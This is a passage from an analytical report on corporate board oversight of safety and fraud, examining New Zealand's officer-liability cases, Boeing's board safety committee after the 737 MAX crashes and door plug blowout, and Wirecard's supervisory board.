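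The best-known case against directors failed. In December 2019 the volcano Whakaari/White Island erupted and killed 22 people, most of them tourists. WorkSafe, the main safety regulator, charged three brothers, whose family owned the island, as directors of the company that licensed the tours. In September 2023 a judge dismissed the charges against them partway through the trial, because the prosecution had not produced enough evidence about what each brother had or had not done as a director.

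The conviction of Tony Gibson, a former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, is the most important so far. Maritime NZ's *Health and safety obligations highlighted in sentencing of former port chief executive* (2025) describes him as the first officer of a large New Zealand company to be found guilty of this breach. The port had a rule that nobody should come within three container widths, about seven metres, of a working crane. On a night shift in August 2020, a foreman let two men work in the bay next to a working crane. The crane accidentally lifted an extra container by one corner, and the container fell and killed Pala'amo Kalati, who was 31.

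The company pleaded guilty. Gibson went to trial, and in November 2024 the judge convicted him of failing to take reasonable steps to ensure and verify that the port had a clear and effective exclusion zone around its cranes. He was fined NZ$130,000 and ordered to pay NZ$60,000 in costs. The High Court dismissed his appeal in March 2026. It accepted that the starting point for the fine "may have been stern" but did not change the fine, according to Courts of New Zealand's *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026). Gibson has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the law firm Duncan Cotterill's *Officer Due Diligence*.

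Gibson's port was much better organised than Pike River, with ten full-time safety staff, outside auditors and an experienced board. The High Court accepted that he did not know night-shift workers were cutting corners. But an earlier death, in 2018, had put him on notice that the port had trouble monitoring how people really worked, and he knew his executives had been slow to carry out that year's audit recommendations. As Duncan Cotterill explain, the courts held that good intentions and useful safety initiatives were not enough. They would very probably have been enough in Delaware, since Gibson had a reporting system and was honestly trying to improve it.

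The case gives less guidance on what part-time directors must do. Gibson complained that the regulator had singled him out, and Simpson Grierson's *High Court upholds Gibson conviction* notes that it charged none of the port's non-executive directors. This and the dismissals over Whakaari suggest that the duty is easier to enforce against a chief executive than against a board. A chief executive has a defined job and a record of decisions, whereas directors decide as a group, usually in private, and a prosecutor has to prove what one of them personally failed to do. Parliament wanted directors to be proactive, but the chief executive they supervise may face the most legal risk.

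### The 2026 reform

In July 2026 New Zealand narrowed the duty, with effect from 1 April 2027. The New Zealand Government's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* explains that officers with a second role in the business, such as chief executives, were unsure how far their duty extended. The duty will cover only their work as officers, and courts will be able to require only the steps listed in the law. Officers will need to know about health and safety only as it relates to their own business.

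This change will probably make little difference to non-executive directors, whose work was already governance. WorkSafe's *Understanding the changes to health and safety law* still tells officers to understand the risks, ensure that the business has resources and processes to manage them, and verify that it uses them. The change might not have prevented Gibson's conviction either, because the conviction rested on two steps that remain on the list in some form, and much of the criticism concerned his oversight of systems and audits.

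Under the wider reform, companies must put critical risks first, meaning those likely to cause death or serious harm if they occur. Here the government has learned from Pike River, where the directors read about minor injuries while methane built up. Critics object mostly to other parts of the reform, such as lighter duties for companies with fewer than 20 workers. The New Zealand Institute of Safety Management's *Legislation* (2026) predicts more harm and more red tape, and mentions the concerns of Sonya Rockhouse and Anna Osborne, who campaign for the Pike River families.

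The reform may yet be repealed or amended. Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law* reports that the opposition Labour Party promised to repeal it, and that New Zealand First, a party in the governing coalition, wanted to revisit parts of it. The election of 7 November 2026 made repeal less likely. Labour and its allies won 58 of 130 seats, too few to govern even with the new Opportunity Party, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). But the governing coalition was one seat short of a majority, and by late November nobody had formed a government.

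### Whether personal liability makes directors probe

The argument for personal liability is that directors who can be punished for not knowing about safety risks will try to find out about them. *Gibson*, by the law firm Anderson Lloyd, advises boards that they may rely on reports only if they also make enquiries, test what they hear and follow it up. Another law firm, Duncan Cotterill, recommends that chief executives visit sites at night and that boards ask whether reports describe how people work or only how they are supposed to work. This advice would have helped Pike River's directors, but the fact that law firms give it does not show that boards follow it.

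Fear of punishment is probably a weak part of the explanation. Gibson faced a maximum fine of NZ$300,000, according to the NZ Herald, and was fined less than half of that. Duncan Cotterill know of no other prosecution under the Act of a chief executive who was not also a director. A law review article, *The Health and Safety at Work Act 2015*, calls the Act's increased deterrence a "myth" in its subtitle. But the duty can work by changing what directors think their job is. Dow ignored Stewart's reports because he believed they were for the managers, not to save money or trouble. A law requiring directors to verify safety would have made that belief very hard to defend.

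One argument against liability is that it drives good directors away. In *Reasonableness does not require perfection* (2026), Anthony Harper expects the Gibson ruling to worry many officers. That is plausible, and the loss of good directors could be worst in dangerous industries. When the mine exploded, Pike River was looking for directors with experience of underground coal mining, who would have been well able to see the risk of joining. But worried directors don't necessarily resign, and some who do may never have intended to ask questions. Showing that the duty does damage in this way would take evidence about who declined board seats and who filled them instead.

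Another concern is that liability rewards paperwork. Business Canterbury's *Legislation* (2026) complains that the old system overemphasised box-ticking. Gibson's case gives this some support, because one fault was that the port had not clearly documented its exclusion zone. The case also shows the limits of paperwork, since the port had plenty of safety documents and the court still asked whether anyone had checked what happened on the wharf. The reform could make the problem worse, because a company that follows an officially approved code for a risk now counts as having met its duty for that risk. The code gives directors something definite to check, but they may then check nothing else.

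Injury figures do not establish whether the directors' duty in section 44 reduced harm. The Pike River Royal Commission found that before the Act New Zealand had a higher rate of workplace deaths than Britain, Australia or Canada, and that the rate had been static in recent years. Brown, in *More will die due to workplace safety changes, heartbroken families say*, counts more than 700 work-related deaths since the 2015 overhaul, or about 70 a year. Comparing the earlier rate with this later count cannot show whether work became safer. Even a consistent series would be hard to interpret, because a single disaster like Pike River equals about 40% of a normal year's deaths. New Zealand also created WorkSafe in 2013 and rewrote companies' own safety duties in the same Act, so any improvement could have come from those changes rather than from section 44.

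The duty also depends on a regulator that checks workplaces before someone dies. Brown describes a timber yard in Timaru where a stack of logs killed a three-year-old boy in 2016, and WorkSafe prosecuted the company. In 2017 a safety consultant recommended a guard for a conveyor belt at the yard, but the company did not have to tell WorkSafe. WorkSafe dealt with the yard only once in the following years, about a different matter. In November 2022 the belt, which still had no guard, killed 23-year-old Ethyn McTier.

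## Boeing: oversight before and after a board safety committee

Boeing, the American aircraft maker, is a better test of what an active safety committee can do than Pike River, whose committee had two members and had stopped meeting. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. No board committee was then responsible for aircraft safety. The board created one in August 2019, filled it with specialists and arranged for managers to send it regular reports. In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

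### The board before the committee

A September 2021 opinion by Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, is perhaps the fullest account of the board's part in the crashes. She let shareholders' derivative claim against the directors proceed because the alleged facts suggested that the board had made no good-faith effort to oversee safety. As in the Blue Bell case, the court had to rely on the complaint and board papers, and no trial ever tested the allegations. The directors objected in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had ruled on a partial record.

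According to the 2021 opinion, none of the board's committees had a charter that mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee was supposed to oversee risk, but it concentrated on financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and managers were not required to report on it. They reported when they saw fit, and mostly sent favourable news or matters of strategy. Some Boeing staff had seen warning signs in the 737 MAX, but nobody told the directors.

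The main fault was in flight-control software called MCAS. It relied on a single sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down if that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the directors about it a week later. In mid-November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS. Muilenburg assured the directors that the press was wrong and the aircraft was safe. The board first discussed the crash on 23 November, on an optional call, and first took it up at a formal meeting in mid-December. In February 2019 the board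 decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished. On 10 March a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

Before the first crash, the board lacked information, as Blue Bell's had. The 19 weeks between the crashes are harder to explain that way. The directors knew that an almost new aircraft had crashed, and they knew from the newspapers which system to ask about. They had the power to stop deliveries or press for the aircraft to be grounded. The board included a former airline chief executive and a former head of an aircraft engine business, who could have questioned Muilenburg's account. According to Zurn, the directors treated the crash as a problem of publicity and lawsuits and accepted what managers told them.

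Closer questioning by the board might not have prevented the second crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had far more expertise than the board and also let the 737 MAX keep flying. But the directors did not find out enough to make a real decision about whether to ground it.

### The Aerospace Safety Committee

The board approved an Aerospace Safety Committee at its August 2019 meeting. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the committee's main job is to "oversee and ensure" safety from an aircraft's design to its maintenance and delivery. Its first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Names New Safety Panel* (2019). Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) gives the committee the more modest role of assisting the board in overseeing safety. The committee must have at least three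 independent directors, with expertise in fields such as aviation, engineering or safety "to the extent possible".

In November 2021 the directors agreed to settle the suit. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a later opinion, sets out the main terms. Boeing received $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid, and agreed to a series of reforms:

- an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, which by then already existed;
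- a new safety organisation inside the company, reporting to both the chief engineer and the committee;
- much fuller safety reports to the board and the committee;
- at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety;
- different people as chief executive and chair.

Boeing itself had agreed to pay far more, including over $2 billion in compensation, in a separate agreement with the Department of Justice over a criminal charge. The department agreed to defer prosecution while Boeing improved its compliance.

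After the reforms, as Zurn describes it, the full board met at least every two months and discussed safety every time. The safety committee, whose members all had relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, about once every six weeks. It received four kinds of report. The first was a risk register, which tracked problems such as incomplete records and debris left inside aircraft. The second covered incidents involving aircraft in use, and directors were supposed to hear of serious ones within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. The third covered Boeing's safety management system, its formal procedure for finding and reducing hazards, and included updates on Speak Up, a confidential channel for employees' concerns. The fourth covered matters that needed special attention, such as how much faulty work had to be redone. The audit committee separately received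 a yearly compliance report.

The reforms gave the board no power it had lacked in 2018. They mainly improved the information directors received, and the added specialists may also have helped the board understand it. The reforms did much less to make directors willing to slow production when the news was bad.

### Four missing bolts

A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines would have an emergency exit. Spirit AeroSystems, which built about 70% of each 737 MAX, sent a fuselage with faulty rivets to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 18 September 2023, workers removed four bolts and opened the plug to repair the rivets. When workers closed it the next day, they did not put the bolts back. Boeing's procedures reserved the job for specialised technicians, but none was working at the time. Nobody had recorded opening the plug, so no inspector checked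 that it was secure.

Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines the following month. The loose plug moved up slightly on each flight. On 5 January 2024 it came off at 14,830 feet, about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, blamed the blowout of a door plug on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers properly (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). It also concluded that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident, and that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" faults in its process for removing parts. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said these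 deficiencies should have been evident to Boeing and the FAA and could have caused other accidents.

The board responded much faster than it had to the Lion Air crash in 2018, when the directors waited 25 days for an optional call. This time the safety committee met within a day and again on 10 and 12 January, and some of its members were due to join a factory inspection that took place on the 18th. But the FAA imposed the strictest measures. It grounded 171 aircraft within hours, and on 24 January it limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Its audit, completed by early March, listed 97 alleged failures to comply with requirements, including quality-control failures at both Boeing and Spirit. Boeing's managers presented the first version of a comprehensive safety and quality plan to the committee at the end of April.

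### Which warnings reached the directors

Shareholders used their right to inspect board papers, then sued again. Their complaint had 95 pages on what directors received over about three years, making it an unusually detailed record of what a board with a safety committee reads. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026, finding no sign that the directors had acted in bad faith.

| Kind of data | What reached directors before the blowout |
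|---|---|
| Incidents in flight | Reports on recent incidents, their causes and Boeing's response |
| Suppliers' defects | Repeated reports of faulty fuselages from Spirit, and a plan for about 12 repair stations to deal with some of them |
| Work done again | A rise of 2.4% since 2022, reported in June 2023 |
| Out-of-sequence work | Regular updates, including a report that supply problems were causing it on another model, the 787 |
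| Experience of the workforce | A warning about a "new and inexperienced workforce" after the pandemic |
| Steps wrongly signed off as complete | Reports from early 2022, with no meaningful improvement by 2023 |
| Missing records of removed parts | News that the FAA had opened investigations and sent formal notices, but, as far as the complaint showed, not what they were about |
| Employees' reports | The number of Speak Up reports, which fell in 2023, and updates on efforts to prevent retaliation, but apparently not the individual accounts of it |

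Accident data could not have helped the directors here. Accidents are so rare in modern aviation that a board that tracks only accidents may see a clean record for years while its factories get worse, much as injury rates misled Pike River's board. By 2022, Boeing's board also received data on defects, which was a substantial improvement on tracking accidents alone.

Those data described nearly every step towards the blowout in general terms. The rivets were a supplier's defect, and repairing them was rework. Inexperienced workers then closed the plug. But a director could not have predicted from a 2.4% rise in rework that somebody would forget four bolts. The most useful figure would have been how often workers removed a part without recording it, because the record triggered an inspection. Boeing's directors had at least a reason to ask for that figure, since they knew that the FAA had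 written to the company, and they needed no engineering knowledge to ask what the letters were about.

False stamping is the clearest case of bad news that reached Boeing's directors. Workers stamp a record to certify that a step is complete, so a false stamp can hide a skipped step. In 2022, managers reported allegations of false stamping to the safety committee, rated the risk as moderate and described two plans to correct the problem. That year they looked for root causes, required new training and simplified instructions. According to the 2023 compliance report, the rate of violations had stayed steady since 2021, and much of the problem was due to confused employees.

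Zurn read these reports as describing a continuing risk that managers were working on, rather than a red flag that obliged the board to act. That reading makes sense for deciding whether directors acted in bad faith, but it is much less reassuring about safety, because three years of effort without improvement is a good reason to doubt the managers' plan. Correcting the stamps might not have prevented the door plug failure, since the stamps were false records and the door plug's record was missing. Both faults meant that inspectors could not trust Boeing's paperwork to show what had happened to an aircraft.

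A fall in Speak Up reports could mean that employees saw fewer problems, or that they had stopped believing it was worth reporting them. An expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes, and the FAA convened, supports the second interpretation. In February 2024 it reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce over safety culture. Employees were confused by the number of reporting channels, which could discourage them from raising concerns. Boeing had also reorganised the unit whose employees carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, which the panel thought had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against them. Directors would have learned almost none of this from a count of reports, but they might have learned it by interviewing factory workers.

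The directors may also have had too much to read. Their lawyers argued in their defence that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and this is a real difficulty for a part-time board. Managers usually presented each problem with a plan for dealing with it, so directors had to work out for themselves which plans were failing.

### A formality, or too little time

One reading of these events is that the committee was a formality that gave directors better reports but changed little in Boeing's factories. It oversaw a safety management system that the NTSB later found inadequate, and FAA auditors needed only weeks to find dozens of alleged violations. The committee also saw the problem with stamping persist and does not seem to have forced a change.

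Defenders of the committee can reply that it had existed for less than four and a half years when the plug came off. During that time the pandemic led Boeing to lay off many employees and hire new ones, and the committee could not restore the lost experience just by asking for it. Boeing's main supplier of fuselages had a similar upheaval. The crashes came from a dangerous design and the blowout from careless assembly, so the board may have repaired one weakness while another developed. Nobody died in the blowout, and the committee may have helped to prevent other accidents that nobody knows about.

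The committee met every six weeks and received a lot of bad news, so it was more than a formality, and factories do take years to repair. But a board can gain time for repairs by slowing production. In December 2022 managers showed the directors yellow and red warnings about staffing, quality, suppliers and factory conditions. They also delayed the target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. By April 2023 they described the risk in their production plans as "manageable". That October the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit to help with its cash shortage and operations.

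Boeing did sometimes slow down, but the opinion gives no example of the board refusing to let production grow until a particular measure of quality improved. The FAA did roughly that in January 2024, when it capped production and said it would not lift the cap until it was satisfied. Boeing's directors could have set such a condition themselves a year earlier, though it would have delayed deliveries. The shareholders alleged that executives' and directors' bonuses depended partly on production and financial targets, which would have made such a decision less attractive. Zurn dismissed that claim with the others, so no court has examined whether pay affected anyone's choices. Of the five conditions, information had improved a great deal by 2023, and willingness had probably become the weaker of the two.

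Like Boeing, the British oil company BP had a serious failure under a board safety committee. It had a board committee for safety, ethics and the environment when its Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, killing 15 workers. In 2007 a panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. The panel recommended an independent monitor who would report to the board on BP's US refineries, and BP appointed one. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, but the monitor had no responsibility for drilling. Both companies gave their boards closer oversight of the kind of danger that had just killed people, and the next failure came from a different part of the business. These two cases suggest, though weakly,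 that a committee should pay most attention to parts of the business where nothing has yet gone wrong.

### Safety oversight in 2025 and 2026

Kelly Ortberg became Boeing's chief executive in August 2024. In June 2025, Homendy said Ortberg had made many safety improvements but needed to do more, according to the Oregon public broadcaster OPB (2025). According to FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*, the NTSB's recommendations included a redesigned door plug and a structured programme to train workers to remove parts and to track the removals. That tracking could give the committee the figure it lacked in 2023.

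The outside pressure on Boeing has eased in some respects. In 2024 the Department of Justice concluded that the blowout and what it revealed put Boeing in breach of the earlier agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty to a felony. A federal judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department settled for a two-year agreement not to prosecute, which required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the families of those who died in the two crashes. In October 2025 the FAA raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. Boeing bought Spirit that December, so Boeing's managers now run the plants that make most of the 737 MAX's fuselage. That should make defects easier to trace and correct, though it also gives the board more factories to oversee.

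The board has kept its committee and its separate chair. Its directors include a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and Bradley Tilden, a former chief executive of the group that owns Alaska Airlines, according to Boeing's *Corporate Governance*. The committee's charter has changed slightly. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) lists certification, the process of getting a regulator to approve an aircraft, among the things the committee helps oversee. The 2021 version did not include it in the committee's purpose, although regulators had already certified the 737 MAX with MCAS.

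Outsiders still have little way to tell whether the committee is working. Boeing's public *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2023) states that the company "continues to enhance oversight of its safety processes and procedures". The audit committee learned from that year's confidential compliance report that the work on false stamping had not yet produced any meaningful improvement. The compliance report became public only because shareholders sued.

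## Wirecard: a supervisory board and a fraud

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments for online merchants, joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion was missing, and a week later it was insolvent. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. Wirecard's supervisory board had received reports about a business that apparently did not exist, whereas at Blue Bell, Pike River and Boeing the reports to directors were missing, vague or too hopeful. DuPont's directors could have tolerated pollution because they believed it was good for shareholders, but Wirecard's supervisors had no such reason to tolerate a fraud.

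### How a supervisory board works

A German supervisory board appoints the members of the management board for up to five years at a time, and can dismiss them early only for good cause, such as a serious breach of duty. It must decide which kinds of transaction need its consent. The management board must report to it on the state of the business at least once a quarter, and any member of the supervisory board can demand a further report to the whole supervisory board. The supervisory board can also inspect the company's books or hire outside experts to do so.

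LG München I's *Vorstandshaftung für unbesicherte Darlehnsvergabe ("Wirecard")* (2024), a Munich court's judgment about Wirecard's lending, explains how far supervisors may rely on managers' reports. In normal times supervisors may trust the management board, which owes them complete openness. They should still check its reports, ask for more where necessary, look into some subjects of their own choosing and raise objections. If the company is in a crisis, or managers have already broken the rules, supervisors must watch the managers much more closely. But supervisors hear about a crisis mainly from managers, who may have caused it.

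### Warnings from 2015 to 2019

Wirecard claimed to process payments through partner companies in countries where it had no licence. The partners supposedly collected the fees and paid Wirecard's share into trust accounts. Three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, accounted for most of Wirecard's operating profit from 2016 to 2018. An expert report for a parliamentary inquiry criticised Wirecard for not disclosing that this revenue never brought in any cash, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. A supervisory board member could have asked where the money was without any special knowledge of payments.

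*Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), the AfD party's dissenting opinion on the inquiry, recounts that the Financial Times first pointed to serious inconsistencies in April 2015, in a series called "House of Wirecard". From early 2016 the press repeatedly alleged that the partner business was invented. Investors were not put off, and the shares traded above €190 in September 2018.

Tina Kleingarn, a former banker, resigned from Wirecard's supervisory board at the end of 2017 over how the company was governed. The board had no audit committee until 2019, although Germany's voluntary governance code recommended one.

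Some supervisory board members did ask good questions. In December 2017 Stefan Klestil, who later became deputy chairman, emailed "fundamental questions" about Ocap, a small finance company in Singapore that had borrowed from Wirecard's own bank. He asked why Wirecard needed Ocap if Wirecard's bank bore the whole risk of default, and noted that Ocap seemed to have little or no experience of the business. He also asked whether several large borrowers defaulting together could ruin the bank. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, wanted the bank to make another loan to Ocap. He typed his answers into the email, writing that Ocap had extensive experience and that simultaneous defaults were practically impossible. Less than three weeks earlier, he had received a paper in which the bank's risk staff declined to support the new loan, partly because Ocap had no experience of its new business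 model.

In June 2019 an anonymous whistleblower wrote to EY, Wirecard's auditor, and the supervisory board's lawyer forwarded the letter to all the board's members. Another letter reached the chairman that November. One of the board's lawyers sent it to the chief financial officer and asked for the management board's view. This is a poor way to handle a complaint about the company's accounts, because it tells the people under suspicion what the whistleblower knows. It might be sensible for a complaint about a branch office.

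### A €100 million loan without consent

In November 2018 the management board decided to lend Ocap €100 million without security. A former Wirecard manager ran Ocap by then, and his wife had held senior sales posts at Wirecard. Wirecard's rules required the supervisory board to approve in advance any loan above €10 million.

At 10.53 on 22 November, a director of Wirecard's bank pointed out that this consent was missing. About two hours later Marsalek's assistant emailed a resolution to Wulf Matthias, the supervisory board's chairman, for his signature. Markus Braun, Wirecard's chief executive, did not wait for the signed resolution. At 16.23 he ordered the bank to transfer the money without further delay, and it did so at 16.47. Matthias's office returned the resolution, with small corrections, at 17.31. His signature could not replace a decision by the whole board, and the other supervisors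 first dealt with the loan on 12 December, when they approved it retrospectively as part of a €500 million credit line.

In June 2019 the board gave the managers more freedom by raising the threshold above which they needed its consent, from €10 million to €80 million for loans and from €15 million to €100 million for financial investments. Klestil later said he had not known that Wirecard had already paid out the €100 million when the board approved the payment. The court thought that the wording of a May 2019 resolution should have made this clear to him, and that he should have asked when Wirecard had paid.

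The earlier cases provide little evidence about whether managers obey a board, because those boards gave so few orders. Wirecard's supervisory board had a formal veto over large loans, but two managers paid out one such loan before the board had voted, and both kept their jobs.

### KPMG's special audit

In October 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard had processed billions of euros through one partner for customers that no longer existed or denied any relationship with it, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*. The supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and the work began in November. KPMG answered only to the supervisory board and was to have unrestricted access to information throughout the group, and Wirecard was to publish the results, according to FF News' *Wirecard commissions independent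 audit*. Thomas Eichelmann, a former chief financial officer of the German stock exchange operator, supported the audit for Wirecard as chairman of the new audit committee.

KPMG got much less access than Wirecard had promised. The NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits* describes missing originals of documents such as bank records, long delays, and outside companies that refused to cooperate. Managers also declined to confirm that they had handed over everything relevant, according to Smith of Investing.com. Outside auditors of AI developers could face the same problem if managers control what the auditors see.

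From late November 2019 to mid-March 2020, KPMG briefed the supervisors almost every week. By 10 March it still had too little evidence to establish that the partner revenue of 2016 to 2018 was real. The supervisors had ordered this examination of past accounts without first restricting what managers could spend, and managers went on sending money to Ocap during the investigation. In December they agreed by email, without involving the supervisory board, to buy €100 million of debt from an Ocap affiliate. In March they lent Ocap another €100 million, again without security, although Wirecard's head of treasury had told the chief financial officer that this was the company's last available cash. Wirecard never got back €140 million of the €200 million.

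KPMG delivered its report on 27 April 2020. It had been unable to trace the partner transactions. The next morning, Wirecard (2020) announced that the audit had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts, which was true only because KPMG had not seen the records that would have settled the matter. Five days after that, the company claimed in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenues "have been verified". Matthias Hauer, a member of parliament, later pointed out in a speech that page 16 of the report already showed about €1 billion missing from trust accounts (*Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020*, 2020).

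EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years but refused to approve those for 2019. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that EY had no adequate evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. Two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said the documents showing the balances were false. Braun resigned on 19 June, and the supervisory board dismissed Marsalek three days later.

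Wirecard collapsed less than eight months after KPMG was hired. KPMG had ample resources and a mandate from the supervisory board, but it could not confirm that the business existed, and it said so in a report that Wirecard had promised to publish. Although KPMG never proved fraud, its report probably made it much harder for EY to accept the same kind of documents for another year.

### Journalists and short sellers

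Many people would give the credit to the journalists and the short sellers (investors who bet on a fall in the share price and published accusations of their own). The evidence largely supports them. According to the court's judgment, the supervisory board hired KPMG because of the press coverage. KPMG's task was to check what the Financial Times had reported. Without the newspaper there would probably have been no special audit, and the supervisors might have gone on approving the managers' reports.

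But journalists had been publishing doubts about Wirecard for more than four years by then, and the company had continued to grow. They could show that customers did not exist but could not demand to see a bank balance. Wirecard denied everything and sued the Financial Times. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's shares, and Munich prosecutors at first investigated journalists. Short sellers were easy to dismiss, even if they were right, because they profited when the price fell. The special audit had the company's authority behind it, so managers had to misdescribe its findings because they could not dismiss them as an attack by outsiders.

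The journalists therefore deserve most of the credit for raising the suspicion, while KPMG and EY made it impossible for investors and lenders to ignore. The supervisory board had the legal power to hire an outside investigator in 2016, when the allegations were already public, and doing so might have prevented most of the later losses.

An earlier audit might also have failed, because an investigation's results depend on who hires the investigators and what they may examine. In early 2019 Wirecard hired a Singapore law firm to look into allegations about its office there. The company published a summary of the findings in March and made some corrections to its accounts, and EY did not object. Wirecard stayed in business for another 15 months.

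### The 2021 reform

Germany responded with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, most of which took effect in July 2021. The act also gave the financial regulator more power and tightened the rules for auditors, but three changes concern supervisory boards directly:

- Listed companies, banks and insurers must have an audit committee.
- The supervisory board must include at least one expert in accounting and another in auditing. Previously a single expert in either subject was enough.
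- Any member of the audit committee can, through its chair, get information directly from the heads of the departments that deal with the committee's work. The management board must hear of the request without delay.

The third change would have helped Klestil most. Lawyers had disagreed about whether supervisors could question employees without going through the management board. Under the new rule, an audit committee member with Klestil's doubts about Ocap could have sought an answer from the head of treasury or of risk. Some of these people at Wirecard knew a good deal. The head of treasury had noticed in November 2018 that he had no supervisory board resolution for the €100 million, but assumed that the management board had obtained one or would.

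Direct access helps less if the department head is part of the fraud. Wirecard's former chief accountant is on trial alongside Braun, though he denies taking part. Even an honest department head may hesitate to speak openly, knowing the management board will learn of the question. No employee's answer could have replaced direct confirmation from a bank in Manila.

The first two changes are useful but would have made less difference. By the autumn of 2019 Wirecard had an audit committee with an experienced chairman, and it then commissioned the special audit, which is some evidence that expertise helps. But supervisors still failed to stop the payments to Ocap. The reform makes supervisors more likely to discover problems, but it does little when a board already knows that managers are breaking its rules and lets them continue.

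### The trials and the claim against the deputy chairman

Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. One of them, Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the prosecution's case and called the accounts "synthetic fictions", according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP* (2026). Braun says that the partner business was real and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others stole the proceeds without his knowledge. No document has so far proved Braun's involvement beyond doubt, but the messages from his phone are missing. The presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the partner business existed. As of early December, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026). Marsalek has been in hiding since 2020.

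If the prosecution is right, Braun, the supervisors' most important source of information, was inventing the company's profits. Braun says his colleagues deceived him. If so, they deceived a chief executive who worked with them every day, and part-time supervisors would have had very little chance of detecting the fraud from reports.

Shareholders are unlikely to recover much from the company itself. The claims filed total €15.4 billion, against assets of about €650 million, and in November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that deceived shareholders can be paid only after ordinary creditors. The insolvency administrator has also sued former managers and supervisory board members. In September 2024 the Munich court ordered Braun, the former finance chief Alexander von Knoop and the former product chief Susanne Steidl to pay €140 million over the money sent to Ocap. The case has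 gone to appeal. The claim against Matthias was interrupted, so the court has not decided it.

The court dismissed the claim against Klestil, although it found that he had objectively breached his duty to supervise. German law is stricter here than Delaware's, because carelessness can be enough for liability. The court held that the supervisory board should have required its consent for much smaller payments, at the latest when KPMG began its work. But the administrator also had to show that this would have prevented the loss. The managers had ignored the old consent rule in 2018, and the court was not convinced that they would have obeyed a stricter one.

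This reasoning has the odd result that the more openly managers defy their supervisors, the harder it becomes to hold the supervisors liable for not giving stricter orders. In deciding whether Klestil had caused the loss, the court considered only whether managers would have followed a stricter consent rule. It did not consider what would have happened if the supervisors had dismissed Braun and Marsalek for paying out €100 million without consent, which would not have required either man's cooperation. Klestil's spokesperson therefore went too far in concluding that supervisory boards are "ultimately powerless" when executives ignore the rules, a remark reported in Sharecast's *Court orders former Wirecard executives to pay €140m*.

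## What studies across many companies show

The Munich court had to guess whether Wirecard's managers would have obeyed a stricter rule. A single case can't settle such a question, because it shows only what happened once, under one board. Researchers can get better evidence by comparing many companies whose boards differ. They have often studied profits and bank losses rather than injuries, so much of their evidence bears only indirectly on safety, but it tests some of the explanations that the older cases suggest.

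### What a collection of disasters leaves out

A list of famous failures omits the harms that boards prevented. Even a director whose question prevents an accident months later will usually never find out.

Studying only companies that had disasters can hide the benefit of a board safety committee. Suppose 100 companies do dangerous work, and 80 of them have such a committee. Over some period, a company without a committee has a 20% chance of a disaster, and a committee halves that to 10%. We should expect eight disasters at companies with committees and four at companies without. Someone who studies only those 12 disasters will find a committee at two thirds of the companies and may well conclude that committees are useless. To see the benefit, they would also have to count the 88 companies that had no disaster.

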